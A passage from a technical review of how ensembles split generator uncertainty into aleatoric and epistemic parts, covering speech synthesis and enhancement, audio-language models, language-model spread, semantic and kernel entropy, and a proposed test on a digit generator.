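Gruber and Buettner preferred the Laplacian kernel because the Gaussian one is known to work poorly in high dimensions. When they repeated the evaluation with the Gaussian kernel, the trends were similar but more erratic, and the correlation between entropy and score was slightly weaker.

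The formulas suggest a reason. If waveform values run from −1 to 1 and speech is fairly quiet, the average differences are small, and both kernels behave like the very wide kernels discussed earlier. The Gaussian variance term then depends almost entirely on each model's average waveform. When outputs differ slightly in timing, peaks and troughs cancel and this average is close to silence. The Laplacian kernel compares the whole range of values at each time point, so it can still detect that one model is louder than another. Neither kernel captures much about how successive values combine into a word.

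The generated waveforms and model checkpoints used up to 400 gigabytes of disk space. With ten models, each evaluation produced 10,000 waveforms.

### Speech enhancement

Timing is less of a problem in speech enhancement, which removes noise from a recording, because the noisy input shows when each sound occurs. Fang, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Uncertainty into Neural Network-based Speech Enhancement*, divided recordings into overlapping windows of 32 milliseconds and each window into frequency bands. For every combination of window and band, called a time-frequency point, their network estimates the clean signal s and a variance λ. The main uncertainty loss at each point is

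log λ + |s − ŝ|² / λ

where ŝ is the network's estimate. A large λ reduces the penalty for an error but increases the first part of the loss. The best λ is therefore the squared error that the network should expect. Because this loss alone tends to overfit, Fang and colleagues combined it with another that compares the finished waveform with the clean one.

The law of total variance splits an ensemble's variance into an aleatoric part, the average λ, and an epistemic part, the variance of the members' estimates ŝ. The researchers used 16 networks that differed in their initial weights and data order, since using 32 brought little further improvement. Such ensembles also gave more accurate uncertainty estimates than dropout.

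To test the estimates, they removed the most uncertain time-frequency points first and tracked the error in the rest. They then measured the area between this error curve and the one obtained by removing the points with the largest true errors first, so a perfect ranking scores zero. The area was 0.110 for the aleatoric part, 0.094 for the epistemic part and 0.067 for their sum. The sum did better than either part alone, so the two parts contain different information about where errors occur. This doesn't establish that each part measures the kind of uncertainty it is named after, because they compared the estimates only with the total error.

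The method also treats every time-frequency point separately, so it cannot represent two complete alternatives. If noise hides whether a speaker said "pat" or "bat", the network can predict a high variance at the relevant points, whereas a generative model can produce "pat" in some samples and "bat" in others.

### Comparing clips by their embeddings

Diffusion models for speech enhancement produce such alternatives, and some contain invented sounds. In *ArtiFree*, Chhaglani, Gao and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a speaker said "culpable homicide", but a recogniser transcribed it as "phelpoval homicide" from one cleaned version of the recording and "pulpable homicide" from another. They enhanced the same recording several times with one model and converted each result into embeddings from wav2vec, a pretrained speech network. The variance of the embeddings was high where the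 sounds were wrong.

Choosing the version whose embedding was most similar to those of the others also reduced the word error rate on a difficult test set, from 0.438 for an average version to about 0.37. Here more variation means more errors, the reverse of the Glow-TTS result. But all the versions come from one model, so their variation corresponds to the entropy term, not to disagreement between models.

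Embeddings can also handle unequal lengths. *Towards Evaluating Generative Audio* (2025) notes that an audio encoder usually gives many vectors per clip, so an MMD can be computed between just two clips, and it uses this to compare a test signal with a reference. A pause or a small delay matters much less because the calculation ignores the order of the vectors. For the same reason, it could miss two swapped words unless the encoder includes enough context in each vector. The vectors from one clip are not independent outputs, so estimating the entropy term still requires generating several clips.

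The Kernel Audio Distance is the usual kernel measure for comparing collections of clips. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) defines it as the unbiased estimate of the squared MMD between the embeddings of generated and reference clips. Computing it between two ensemble members' outputs for one prompt would measure their disagreement, but such comparisons between trained audio generators are hard to find, even in work from 2025 and 2026.

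The default kernel settings might miss some kinds of disagreement. In *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026) compared two samples of 780 real music or audio embeddings after altering one sample in a known way. With its default width, the Gaussian kernel detected a small shift in the average in all 20 runs, but detected a rotation, which changes how features vary together but not their average or total spread, in only 1 to 4. A much narrower kernel detected the rotation in at least 18 runs, but an even narrower one mostly missed the shift. An ensemble experiment would usually have far fewer than 780 outputs per member for one prompt, so it makes sense to test the kernel on known differences first.

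### Music and audio-language models

Much of the recent work on uncertainty in audio concerns models that answer questions about a recording in text, and it mostly uses one trained model. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2026) compared five single-model methods for estimating uncertainty. Comparing the meanings of sampled answers, or prompting the model to check its own answer, usually predicted errors better than the probability of the whole token sequence. The ranking of the methods was less stable on tests with invented sounds or unanswerable questions.

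A model's uncertainty about its answer may not reflect the audio input. Grace and Wang (2026), in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, removed the audio from multiple-choice tests. Average accuracy fell by 17.8 percentage points, but the entropy of the first answer token, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by only 0.016. The uncertainty scores also became worse at identifying wrong answers.

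Maheshwari and Raina (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, split entropy into two parts but considered an ensemble of separately trained music models far too expensive. They ran one model four times on each of 1,187 multiple-choice questions, with the options in a different order each time. For each uncertainty measure, they discarded the most uncertain answers first and computed the area under the curve of remaining errors, where lower is better. The average entropy of the four runs scored 0.261, the entropy of a single run 0.293, the mutual information 0.306, and discarding answers at random 0.407.

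Mutual information did worst because the runs often disagreed on questions that their pooled prediction got right. All four runs used the same weights, so their disagreement measured sensitivity to the order of the options. It is little evidence of whether separately trained models would disagree about the music.

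## Text: tokens, whole answers and meanings

Unlike most image and audio generators, language models provide probabilities, so one can calculate exactly how much the members of an ensemble disagree about the next token. But users care about the whole answer, and mostly about its meaning.

Models can disagree at one level and agree at another. If two models are asked for the capital of Australia, and one outputs "Canberra" and the other "It's Canberra", they disagree on the first token and on the whole sequence, but the meaning is the same. If one outputs "The capital is Canberra" and the other "The capital is Sydney", they agree on every token but the last, but the answers contradict each other.

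### Spread: disagreement about the next token

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measure disagreement about the next token by the spread, which is the members' average log loss minus the log loss of their pooled prediction. They consider arithmetic pooling, which averages the members' probabilities, and geometric pooling, which averages the logarithms of those probabilities and converts the averages back to probabilities that sum to 1. The table applies both methods to two models, one that gives "yes" a probability of 90 per cent and one that gives it 50 per cent. All values are in bits.

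| | If the answer is "yes" | If the answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss of the two models | 0.576 | 2.161 |
| Loss of the arithmetic pool | 0.515 | 1.737 |
| Loss of the geometric pool | 0.415 | 2.000 |
| Arithmetic spread | 0.061 | 0.424 |
| Geometric spread | 0.161 | 0.161 |

Unlike the arithmetic spread, the geometric spread does not depend on which answer is right, so one can compute it without knowing the answer. It equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the geometric pool to the members, which is the Bregman information for the log score.

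Mutual information measures how much arithmetic pooling raises the entropy, while spread measures how much pooling lowers the loss. For the two models in the table, the mutual information is 0.147 bits, slightly less than the geometric spread. The two measures are nearly equal when the members make similar predictions. If one member gives "yes" a probability of 60 per cent and the other gives it 50 per cent, both measures round to 0.0073 bits.

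The advantage of spread is that it forms part of a model's reducible loss:

average member loss − irreducible loss = spread + (loss of the pool − irreducible loss)

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the spread the visible part of epistemic uncertainty. The term in brackets, the reducible loss that remains after pooling, is the invisible part.

### The visible share in larger models

To see how the two parts change with model size, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made 72 comparisons of public language models on web text from August 2026. In 28, the ensemble members differed only in their random seed. Another 27 were between reruns or models with small changes to the training recipe, and 17 were between models with larger differences, such as a Qwen2.5 model and a Qwen3 model of similar size. The largest models had 671 billion parameters.

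Within each family of models, the spread fell roughly as N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ was between 0.12 and 0.20. A tenfold increase in size thus removes 24 to 37 per cent of the spread. The invisible part fell faster, with exponents from 0.24 to 0.33, so the same increase removes 42 to 53 per cent of it. As models grow, the spread among ensemble members shrinks but makes up a larger share of what the models have left to learn.

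The exponents are approximate. For Pythia, a family of open research models, leaving out the two smallest sizes changes γ from 0.14 to 0.20.

A bigger difficulty is that the visible share depends on the irreducible loss of web text, which nobody knows. The next table shows this dependence for Delphi, a family of open models with three seeds at each size. Between 447 million and 9.7 billion parameters, the average loss fell from 0.960 to 0.644 bits per byte, while the spread, corrected for the small number of ensemble members, fell from 0.045 to 0.023.

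| Assumed irreducible loss (bits per byte) | Visible share at 447 million | Visible share at 9.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.38 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.46 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.48 | 9.3% | 14.4% |

If the irreducible loss were zero, the share would shrink with size. For the public families, the trend reverses at an irreducible loss between 0.21 and 0.29 bits per byte. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate the irreducible loss at 0.46, with a range of 0.38 to 0.48. The upper limit is firm because it is the lowest loss that any model they tested achieved on this text. The lower limit is less certain because it comes from extrapolating the fitted curves. A growing share is therefore likely, but they did not measure it directly. They measured the fall in spread directly, and that result does not depend on the irreducible loss.

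Even if the curves still hold at a trillion parameters, they predict visible shares of only 17 to 33 per cent, depending on the family. It is also unclear which part of the loss follows a power law. If the whole reducible loss does, the visible share would eventually exceed 100 per cent, which is impossible. Both versions fit the existing models about equally well.

Spread varies with some things that should affect epistemic uncertainty. It was higher, sometimes several times higher, on specialised material such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked mathematics than on ordinary web text. But in small models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained, more training data made little difference to the spread after the first 25 bytes per parameter. More data ought to reduce epistemic uncertainty, so spread is at best an incomplete measure of it.

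They also tested whether spread shows where in a text a model has more to learn. The true next-token probabilities are unknown, so they used a larger model's predictions instead and measured how far the members' predictions were from those. They then predicted that distance at 1,280 positions per family, using either the spread or a single member's entropy. The table gives the share of the variation in distance that each explained for the largest models tested.

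| Family | Spread | Entropy of one member |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 35% | 27% |
| DataDecide | 27% | 13% |
| Qwen | 54% | 10% |
| Delphi | 35% | 12% |

Spread did better in all four families at these sizes, but entropy did better at every size for the researchers' own small models. The larger model in the Qwen and Delphi tests came from the same family as the ensemble members, so errors common to the family would not be counted.

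### Mutual information over whole sequences

Adding up the models' disagreement on each token does not give their disagreement about the whole answer. Suppose one model always answers "New Delhi" and another always answers "Los Angeles". The mutual information between the answer and the choice of model is 1 bit, the maximum for two models. The first word already identifies the model, so the second word adds no information.

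We can now compare the models one word at a time. They disagree completely on the first word, which gives 1 bit. After "New", the model that produces "Los Angeles" has to continue a text it would never have started, and it might well produce "York". After "Los", the other model might produce "Alamos", in which case they disagree completely again and the total is 2 bits.

The exact calculation needs the probability of every possible sequence under every member, and even for short answers there are far too many sequences to list. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, therefore looked for approximations. One can draw an answer y from a randomly chosen member and compute

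log (probability of y under that member / probability of y under the pool)

The average over many draws converges to the mutual information, but computing it requires separate outputs from each member. A translation or speech recognition ensemble normally generates outputs only from the pool.

Malinin and Gales tried two measures that need only the pool's outputs. One averages the token-level mutual information along each output. As the example of the cities suggests, this does not converge to the sequence-level value, however many outputs one draws. The other is a new measure, the reverse mutual information:

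average over pooled outputs y of [log pool(y) − average over members of log member(y)]

This does converge, but to a reverse version of mutual information, which averages the divergence from the pool to each member instead of from each member to the pool. It has the same form as the geometric spread but uses the arithmetic pool. It rises sharply when a member assigns almost no probability to an output that is likely under the pool.

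They divided all the measures by output length, because longer sequences tend to have higher entropy. They also replaced random sampling with beam search, which keeps a few of the most likely partial outputs at each step, and weighted the finished outputs by their probabilities.

An ensemble can average its models' probabilities over complete answers or at every token. If one model answers "New Delhi" and the other "Los Angeles", averaging over complete answers gives each 50 per cent. Averaging at every token gives four answers 25 per cent each, including "New York", which neither model would produce alone. Token-level averaging still worked slightly better in the experiments.

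### Ensembles for translation and speech recognition

Malinin and Gales trained ten models to translate English into German, ten to translate it into French, and six to transcribe English speech. Within each ensemble, the models differed only in their random starting weights. Pooling the speech models' predictions reduced the word error rate from 5.6 to 4.2 per cent on clear recordings and from 14.7 to 11.3 per cent on harder ones.

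They then tested whether uncertainty could identify inputs unlike the training data. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. The translation results are for English to German.

| Unfamiliar input | Pooled entropy | Token-level mutual information | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
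| Speech: harder recordings | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Speech: meetings | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Speech: French | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Translation: transcribed speech | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Translation: English with shuffled words | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Translation: French text | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Translation: German text | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

In speech recognition, all three measures work about equally well, because a recording usually has one correct transcription and there is little aleatoric uncertainty to separate out. Disagreement between the ensemble members is much more useful in machine translation, where a sentence has many good translations.

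The French and German texts show the largest difference. When a model expecting English received one of these texts, it often copied the input to the output with high confidence. Pooled entropy was therefore lower than for ordinary English, and it detected these texts worse than chance. The members' probabilities still differed enough for reverse mutual information to detect most of them.

Pooled entropy was better than reverse mutual information at finding bad outputs. Malinin and Gales replaced outputs with correct ones, starting with the most uncertain, and measured how quickly the average quality improved. On a scale from 0 for a random order to 100 for a perfect one, pooled entropy scored 46 for English to German and reverse mutual information scored 29. For clear speech, the scores were 66 and 61. The translation scores are hard to interpret because the quality measure counts overlap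 with one human translation, so good translations that use other words are penalised.

### Comparing meanings

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, ignores differences in wording. The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw several answers to the same question.
2. Use a language model trained to recognise whether one sentence implies another to group answers with the same meaning.
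3. Compute the Shannon entropy of the groups' shares.

If 60 per cent of the answers have one meaning, 30 per cent another and 10 per cent a third, the semantic entropy is 1.30 bits. The ordinary entropy rule applies to an ensemble once you sort all the members' answers into the same set of meaning groups.

Kernel entropy averages the similarity between the answers' embeddings instead of sorting the answers into fixed groups, which helps when meanings differ by degree. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, point out that grouping cannot express how "extremely high", "somewhat high" and "moderate" temperatures relate to one another.

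In 2024, Gruber and Buettner compared these measures on six of Meta's 2022 OPT models, ranging from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They sampled 20 answers to each of 7,983 questions about short passages from the CoQA dataset, and 10 answers to each of 17,943 trivia questions from TriviaQA. They used each model on its own, so the experiment tested the entropy term but not the variance term.

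The task was to predict whether the model's answer was right, meaning that its RougeL score exceeded 0.3. This score is twice the number of words in the longest sequence that the answer and the reference share in the same order, divided by the total number of words in both. In earlier work, the rule had matched human judgements for 89 per cent of CoQA answers and 96 per cent of TriviaQA answers. It can still fail in obvious ways. The answer "I think that the capital city is Paris" scores 0.22 against the reference "Paris" and counts as wrong, while "a dose of 50 mg" scores 0.8 against "a dose of 5 mg" and counts as right.

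Kernel entropy predicted correctness better than semantic entropy and the other measures for almost every model. One version needs no embeddings because its kernel counts shared pairs of neighbouring tokens. It was less accurate, but it beat lexical similarity, a simpler measure of word overlap between answers, in 11 of 12 comparisons.

The choice of embedding network mattered more than the choice of kernel. Gruber and Buettner tried five networks, three of which had been trained on TriviaQA's training questions. All five performed similarly on CoQA, but on TriviaQA two of those three did better than the rest, which they attribute to this training. They consider it unfair to compare such networks with methods that never used the dataset, so their main results use a network that had not been trained on it.

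Kernel entropy has a small advantage over semantic entropy with newer models. Walha and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-4 and Meta's LLaMA 4 Maverick on 300 questions from each of two datasets. The table shows the probability that a wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a right one.

| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy | Kernel entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, TriviaQA | 0.847 | 0.859 |
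| Phi-4, Natural Questions | 0.762 | 0.777 |
| LLaMA 4, TriviaQA | 0.716 | 0.739 |
| LLaMA 4, Natural Questions | 0.702 | 0.706 |

Their embedding network was one of the three trained on TriviaQA, which may have helped kernel entropy on that dataset. With only 300 questions per dataset, differences this small could also be due to chance.

### Two questions, four outcomes

Walha and colleagues give "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?" as an example of an ambiguous question. The answer is the New York Yankees if the question is about teams and Yogi Berra if it is about players. The earlier question about the botanist's birthplace is clear, but the models may not have learned the answer. The next table shows how an ensemble of two models might answer each question, with the answers grouped by meaning.

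| Question | What the two models do | Entropy term | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Series | Both give the Yankees and Berra equally often | 1 bit | 0 |
| World Series | One always gives the Yankees, the other always Berra | 0 | 1 bit |
| Birthplace | Each always gives a different invented town | 0 | 1 bit |
| Birthplace | Both give the same two towns equally often | 1 bit | 0 |

Kernel entropy and the variance term show the same pattern.

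The usual reading is right when both models recognise that the baseball question is ambiguous, and when each model invents a different birthplace for the botanist. It is wrong when the models know all about baseball but interpret the question differently, because they then seem ignorant. It is also wrong when they share the same vague guess about the botanist, because the question then seems to have two valid answers. No calculation from these answers alone can correct this, because both questions produce the same numbers.

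### Varying the question instead of the model

In 2024, Hou and colleagues proposed input clarification ensembling, which provides the missing information by asking clearer versions of the question. A language model rewrites the question in several more specific ways, such as "Which team has won the most World Series?" and "Which player has won the most World Series?", and the model under test answers each version several times.

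The entropy rule still applies, but its two terms swap meanings. Differences between the answers to different versions now count as aleatoric uncertainty, because they come from the ambiguity of the question. Variation among the answers to one version counts as epistemic, because it remains even when the question is clear. For the baseball question, the model always gives the same answer to a given version, so the whole bit of entropy is aleatoric. If a model alternates between two birthplaces however the question is phrased, the whole bit is epistemic.

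Walha and colleagues replaced the grouping of answers with a graded measure, the von Neumann entropy. They compute the similarity between every pair of answers, put the values in a matrix and divide it by the number of answers. The eigenvalues of this matrix are never negative and sum to 1, so they can be treated as probabilities, and their Shannon entropy is the von Neumann entropy. If the answers fall into perfectly distinct groups, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the answers and the result equals the semantic entropy. For two answers with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.47 bits. It would be 1 bit if the two answers were entirely different and 0 if they were identical.

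They tested the aleatoric part on 200 questions from AmbigQA, in which human annotators had marked the ambiguous ones, and on AmbigInst, an artificial set of instructions. The table gives the probability that an ambiguous input scores higher than a clear one.

| Method | Phi-4, AmbigQA | LLaMA 4, AmbigQA | Phi-4, AmbigInst | LLaMA 4, AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
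| Kernel entropy | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Clarified questions, grouped answers | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Clarified questions, von Neumann entropy | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

On the natural questions in AmbigQA, the ordinary entropies are no better than guessing, while clarification helps moderately. GPT-4o wrote the clarified versions and decided how many to write, up to ten. If it writes only one, the aleatoric part is automatically zero, so some of the success may reflect GPT-4o's judgement of the question rather than the behaviour of the model under test.

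The estimator also compares every answer with itself, which causes the leak described in the section on estimating disagreement. In the extreme case, a model gives ten answers to each of ten versions and all 100 answers are entirely different. The total entropy is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and the entropy within each version is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The method would report the difference, also 3.32 bits, as ambiguity even if the wording had no effect on the model.

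Walha and colleagues did not test the epistemic part separately. The sum of the epistemic and aleatoric parts predicted wrong answers better than the other methods on TriviaQA, with scores of 0.92 for Phi-4 and 0.85 for LLaMA 4, and about as well as the best of them on Natural Questions. Interpreting the epistemic part as ignorance assumes that every clarified question has only one right answer. A model that knows many desert animals would appear ignorant when told to "Name an animal that lives in the desert", even though the request is already clear.

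Varying both the question and the model would distinguish most of these cases. Applying the entropy rule twice gives

total = entropy of one model's answers to one version + differences between versions + differences between models on the same version

If one model always answers with the Yankees and the other with Berra, asking specifically about teams removes their disagreement, but models that have each invented a different birthplace for the botanist would still disagree after a more specific question. The first term would still be hard to interpret, because it could reflect either a vague guess or several right answers.

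### Disagreement between different models

Most people can't train several large language models from different seeds, but they can send one question to several existing models. Because these models differ in data and design, comparing them may also expose errors that the members of a seed ensemble share. At 1 billion parameters, the curves fitted by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give a spread of 0.042 bits per byte for pairs of Qwen models from successive generations, compared with 0.030 to 0.039 for the seed ensembles. The gap is modest, and the model families differ in other ways too.

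Unequal ability complicates the comparison. In the earlier example of two models that give "yes" 90 and 50 per cent, suppose that "yes" is right and that the more confident model's confidence is justified. That model's loss is 0.152 bits, compared with 0.415 bits for the geometric pool. The spread is positive because pooling improves on the average of the two models, but the better model alone does better still. The disagreement mostly measures gaps in the weaker model's knowledge. This is a reason to choose models of similar ability, as in the method for detecting confident failures described at the start.

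Models from different developers may also share much of their training text, and some models are closely related. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest pair that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested, share their early training. Agreement between such models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones.

### Estimating variance from one model's gradients

Many recent language models write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Generating several such traces from several models takes a great deal of computation, so Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, approximate the variance term with one model. If small changes to the weights would greatly change the probability p of an output, the training data presumably do not determine that probability well. Their estimate is

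variance of p ≈ ‖∇p‖²

where ∇p is the list of derivatives of p with respect to every weight. To derive it, treat p as a linear function of small changes to the weights, and assume that these changes are independent and equally large on average. The constant for their size drops out, so the values are not comparable between models.

For the aleatoric part, they use p(1 − p), the coin's noise term, and the entropy of the next token. They compute all three quantities at each step for both the next token and the model's final answer, which gives six curves per trace. They summarise each curve by its average near the beginning, middle and end, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line.

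A simple classifier used these 30 numbers to predict whether the final answer was right. The researchers tested it on five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On primary-school mathematics problems, the probability that it rated a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one was 0.73 to 0.81, depending on the model. In the best case, the first 300 tokens were enough to reach 0.80. On logic puzzles, the results ranged from 0.52, barely better than chance, to 0.80.

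In traces that led to wrong answers, the aleatoric measures and the variance estimate for the next token were generally higher, but the variance estimate for the final answer was lower. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that the model takes poorly supported steps towards a wrong answer that nevertheless resembles its training data. The contrast between the higher aleatoric measures and the lower final-answer estimate does not follow from the formulas alone. For a yes-or-no choice with probability p and log-odds z, ∇p equals p(1 − p)∇z, so a higher p(1 − p) would also raise the variance estimate if nothing else changed.

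If their explanation is right, a low variance estimate for the final answer can be a warning sign, contrary to the usual reading. But they did not compare the estimate with the disagreement between separately trained models, so it is unclear whether a real ensemble would show the same pattern. The estimate covers only small changes to one set of trained weights, whereas the weights of models trained from different seeds usually differ much more.

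## How the separation can be tested

Testing whether the entropy term measures aleatoric uncertainty requires knowing the true noise. For images, speech and text, the true noise is almost never known, so most studies check only whether an uncertainty score predicts error. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) describes this as the usual practice for language models and notes that fewer studies explicitly distinguish the two kinds. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, assumes that its question sets contain little ambiguity and treats aleatoric effects as negligible.

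### What the published correlations establish

The best-known evidence of this kind for generators comes from the digit experiment, where kernel entropy correlated with the kernel score at about 0.95, as did variance with the squared MMD. Gruber writes of the entropy results that "a theoretical explanation is missing" but suspects that the linear relation is no coincidence. The formulas for the kernel score explain much of it, though this explanation is an inference from the formulas that Gruber and Buettner did not publish.

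The expected kernel score is ‖P‖² − 2⟨P, Q⟩, where P is the model's distribution and Q the true one. For a perfect model, this score equals the kernel entropy for every input, so their correlation across inputs is exactly 1.

The average score also equals the entropy for an imperfect model, as long as the model is calibrated. Among inputs for which a calibrated model predicts the same distribution P, the true distributions Q average to P. Suppose a model is certain and right about easy questions, but on obscure ones gives 50 per cent probability to each of two answers, only one of which is right. With the identity kernel, and with 1 added to both quantities, the entropy and the expected score are both 0 for the easy questions and both 0.5 for the obscure ones. They are perfectly correlated, even though the true noise is zero and all of the entropy comes from the model's ignorance.

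A strong positive correlation is therefore evidence that the model is well calibrated, but not that its entropy is aleatoric. A calibrated model would show a negative correlation only by chance, so the Glow-TTS result suggests that the speech models were poorly calibrated, at least as measured with that kernel. A more direct test is possible for the digits, because InfiMNIST supplies enough true images to estimate the noise and compare it with the entropy digit by digit.

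The correlation between variance and squared MMD has a similar explanation. Averaged over training runs, the squared MMD from the truth equals the bias plus the variance. The variance must therefore track this average whenever the bias is small, is constant across inputs, or rises and falls with the variance. The table shows three invented cases, each with four inputs whose variances are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004.

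| Bias of the four inputs (thousandths) | Squared MMD (thousandths) | Correlation with variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 11, 2, 3, 4 | −0.63 |

In the second case, most of the error is bias, but the correlation is still perfect. In the third, the input with the lowest variance has the largest error, as the rare zeros did after mode collapse. The correlation was high in the main digit experiment, but the bias stayed small there, so the result does not show that variance would reveal such an error.

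The weaker correlations in that experiment, between entropy and squared MMD and between variance and kernel score, are more informative because they show that entropy and variance ranked the ten digits differently. If the two rankings had been nearly the same, each term would have correlated about equally well with both errors.

### Why predicting errors does not test the split

Suppose a test has equal numbers of three kinds of question. Some ask for the result of a fair coin toss, some ask about obscure facts for which the model assigns a probability of one half to each of two answers, and the rest are easy. The table gives the correct uncertainties in bits.

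| Question | Wrong answers | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Obscure fact | 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Easy fact | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we pick a wrong answer and a right answer at random, the wrong one has the higher total uncertainty with probability 0.75, counting ties as half. For the correct epistemic score, the probability is only 0.625, because that score correctly excludes the uncertainty from the coin tosses. A method that simply labels half of the total epistemic and the other half aleatoric doesn't distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty at all. But each half ranks the answers exactly as the total does, so its epistemic score reaches 0.75 and predicts errors better than the correct one.

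An estimate of one kind of uncertainty may rise with that kind and still measure only the total. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea et al., 2024) calls this the total uncertainty trap. The paper therefore also requires orthogonality, which means that an estimate should not change when only the other kind of uncertainty changes.

Dividing the test questions into familiar and unfamiliar ones does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because a model can lack knowledge about a familiar kind of question and an unfamiliar question can be ambiguous. *Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs* (2025) used this division with Llama-2-7b-chat. It treats good performance on familiar question sets as evidence that a method handles aleatoric uncertainty, and good performance on an unfamiliar set as evidence that it handles epistemic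 uncertainty.

### Experiments that could fail

A better test is to change one kind of uncertainty and see which term changes. Adding training data of the same kind should reduce the variance term and leave the entropy term close to the noise level. Adding known noise to the outcomes should raise the entropy term by a predictable amount.

Added noise can raise the variance term even when the separation works, because more varied outcomes take more data to learn. Suppose a learner copies the frequencies of the n outcomes it has seen for an input, and let D be the probability that two true outcomes differ. With the identity kernel, its variance is D/n, and the entropy term plus 1 averages D(1 − 1/n). If extra noise raises D from 0.5 to 0.75, both values rise by half. The expected result depends on the measure, however. For a coin and a large n, mutual information stays near 0.72/n bits unless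 one side never comes up.

This matters for any score that counts a rise in the epistemic estimate as contamination. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) randomly replaces between 10 and 50 per cent of the training labels, then divides the percentage rise in the epistemic estimate by the percentage rise in the aleatoric one. A ratio of 0 means perfect separation and 1 means complete mixing, and the paper treats anything above 0.3 as substantial contamination. If this ratio were applied to the kernel terms, with 1 added to the entropy term, the learner that copies frequencies would score 1 even though both of its terms behave as they should.

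Researchers can test the separation without adding artificial noise if they have more than one human answer per input. Two answers per input are enough to estimate the average noise over a test set. For example, if a speaker recorded each of 100 sentences twice, researchers could compare how similar the two recordings are with how similar two clips that a model generates from the same sentence are. Ranking individual sentences by noise would take many more recordings of each one. Human answers can also differ because some people are wrong, so their spread is an imperfect measure of the noise.

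Unfamiliar inputs should raise the variance term, but they are a weaker test of separation because a score for total uncertainty would also rise, and the noise for such inputs is usually unknown.

The simplest check is to run the method on several copies of one trained model, for which the estimated epistemic variance should average zero. Some published measures would fail this check. *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025) compared stories that language models wrote under five decoding strategies, which are rules for choosing the next token, and labelled the variance between strategies epistemic. It made up 64.9 to 72.0 per cent of the total variance for two base models and 39.4 to 50.5 per cent for models tuned to follow instructions. A model's weights are the same under every strategy, so this variance comes from the decoding settings and not from what the model has failed to learn.

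### A test for an image generator

Digit generators are small enough that one experiment can combine these checks. The design below is a proposal, and its expected values come from the formulas for the learner that copies frequencies.

1. Invent 900 symbols to serve as inputs. Each stands for one, two or four equally likely digits and has 5, 20 or 80 training images, with 100 symbols for each of the nine combinations. This takes 31,500 images from InfiMNIST.
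2. Train ten models, each on its own freshly drawn images. Train another ten on a single shared dataset with different seeds. Keep the architecture and the number of training steps the same.
3. Generate 20 images per symbol with each model, without guidance. Let a fixed classifier name the digit in each image, with an extra label for illegible ones, and apply the identity kernel to the names.

The table gives the expected values for the ten models with separate data. For symbols that stand for a single digit, all three quantities are zero.

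| Digits per symbol | Training images | True D | Entropy term plus 1 | Variance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.009 |

For a single symbol, sampling error alone gives the variance estimate a standard deviation of about 0.012, which would hide the smaller values. Averaging over 100 symbols reduces it to about 0.001. Real networks will not match the table exactly, because they can also learn from other symbols, for instance that no symbol stands for three digits. If the usual interpretation is correct, the entropy term plus 1 should stay near the true D however much data there is, and the variance term should fall as the number of images grows.

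Each failure would have a recognisable pattern. If the entropy term is high for single-digit symbols with five images and falls with more data, it includes epistemic uncertainty. If the variance is low but the generated frequencies are far from the true ones, the models share a bias. The ten models with shared data would show how much a seed ensemble misses. In the extreme case, they would all reproduce the same frequencies and so have no variance, but their average error would be as large as before.

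Two more checks are easy to add. The variance should be higher for symbols that never appear in training than for symbols with five images. If the ensemble is ten copies of one model, the variance estimates should average zero.

### Evidence from classifiers

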